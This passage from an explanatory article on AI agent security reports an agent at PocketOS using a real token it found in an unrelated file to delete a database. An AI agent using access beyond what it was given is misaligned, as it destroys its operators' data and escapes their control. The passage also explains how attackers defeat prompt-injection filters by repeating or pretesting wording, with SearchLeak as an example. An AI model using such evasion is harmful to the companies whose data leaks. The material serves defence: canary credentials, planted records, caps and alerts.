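MiniMax's explanation would account for automated visits, though saving addresses from Zero Data Retention requests still conflicts with what customers expect. It is harder to explain another incident that way, in which someone posted a link in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos had sent it in a prompt, and people opened it from six devices in Beijing and Shanghai. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters, so somebody had kept the rest. KBY Technologies says this person must have had the full prompt, but a log of web addresses would have been enough. Dragos has not said whether the laboratory was MiniMax.

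Attempts to use a planted password are stronger evidence that data has moved. On a marketplace that gives each request to the cheapest seller, some sellers recorded customers' prompts. One person in France took passwords from two of them and tried to log in to a server remotely, typing each attempt by hand.

The absence of an alert proves little, because a thief can copy a prompt and never use the secret in it. Someone looking for business plans might ignore an AWS key. A planted credential also triggers an alert only after the data has left. The three breaches don't show how common such thefts are, since Dragos did not choose its providers at random.

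Three days after Moore's article, OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, removed three providers and withdrew the Zero Data Retention label from 125 endpoints (the entry points for particular models), according to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). Some of these removals were precautionary, and the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. OpenRouter is now adapting Dragos's method for regular testing. It had not named the three providers by 1 December, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), so customers can't tell from the announcement whether these are the three that Dragos found.

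A company can plant secrets in its own systems too. Suppose the shop adds ten invented customers to a database of 10,000, each with an email address that nobody else uses. A message to one of those addresses would mean the record had left the database. If someone copied half the records at random, the chance of taking at least one invented customer would be 99.9%. For 500 records it would be about 40%, and for a single record 0.1%. Planted records are therefore much more likely to reveal bulk theft than a small leak such as the disputed payment. They also work only if the thief writes to the invented customers.

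A planted credential could also catch the company's own agent. PocketOS's agent found a real token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a database. If the file had contained a planted token instead, the attempt would have failed and alerted the staff.

### Is a filter that stops 95% of attacks worth having?

In the article that introduced the lethal trifecta, Willison objected to products that promise to detect 95% of prompt injections. In web security, he argued, that is a failing grade, because attackers look for the cases that get through. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a good chance of getting at least one through:

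1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

After 100 attempts, the chance that at least one gets past the filter is over 99%. An attacker who finds wording that works can also reuse it on other companies, so a filter's average success rate is a poor predictor of how it will perform against someone who keeps trying.

Detecting failed attempts can also help. If the company blocks the sender and pauses the agent after the first alert, the attacker gets one attempt instead of 20, and the chance of success falls from 64% to 5%. This works against an attacker who has to practise on the target. But one who can buy the same product can test messages on their own account without alerting the target, then send only the one that works.

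The base-rate problem also affects automatic blocking. The detector in the earlier example would stop 10,000 harmless calls a day. A company could instead block automatically only on the strongest signals, such as the use of a planted credential. For weaker signals, it could reduce how much data the agent may read until someone has checked them.

A volume cap makes detection more valuable by limiting what a thief can take before people respond. Detection is still necessary because the loss keeps growing until someone stops the theft. Suppose a thief with a stolen token can export 3,000 records a minute, and an employee revokes the token after 40 minutes. The thief gets 120,000 records. With a cap of 200 records an hour, the thief gets 200 in the same 40 minutes. But if nobody noticed for five days, as at WorkOS, the thief could take 200 × 24 × 5 = 24,000 records without exceeding the cap.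 Jobs that need thousands of records, such as the weekly sales report, can run under a separate account with a higher limit.

Neither measure helps much when one item is enough to cause serious harm. SearchLeak could take a security code from a single email subject line. An attacker may also use a stolen key before anyone reads the alert, so revocation has to be automatic.

Willison's objection therefore rules out using a filter to justify an agent with the lethal trifecta, but it doesn't rule out using one as an alarm. A company should set the agent's access on the assumption that the filter will fail, then use the filter's alerts to cut off access sooner.
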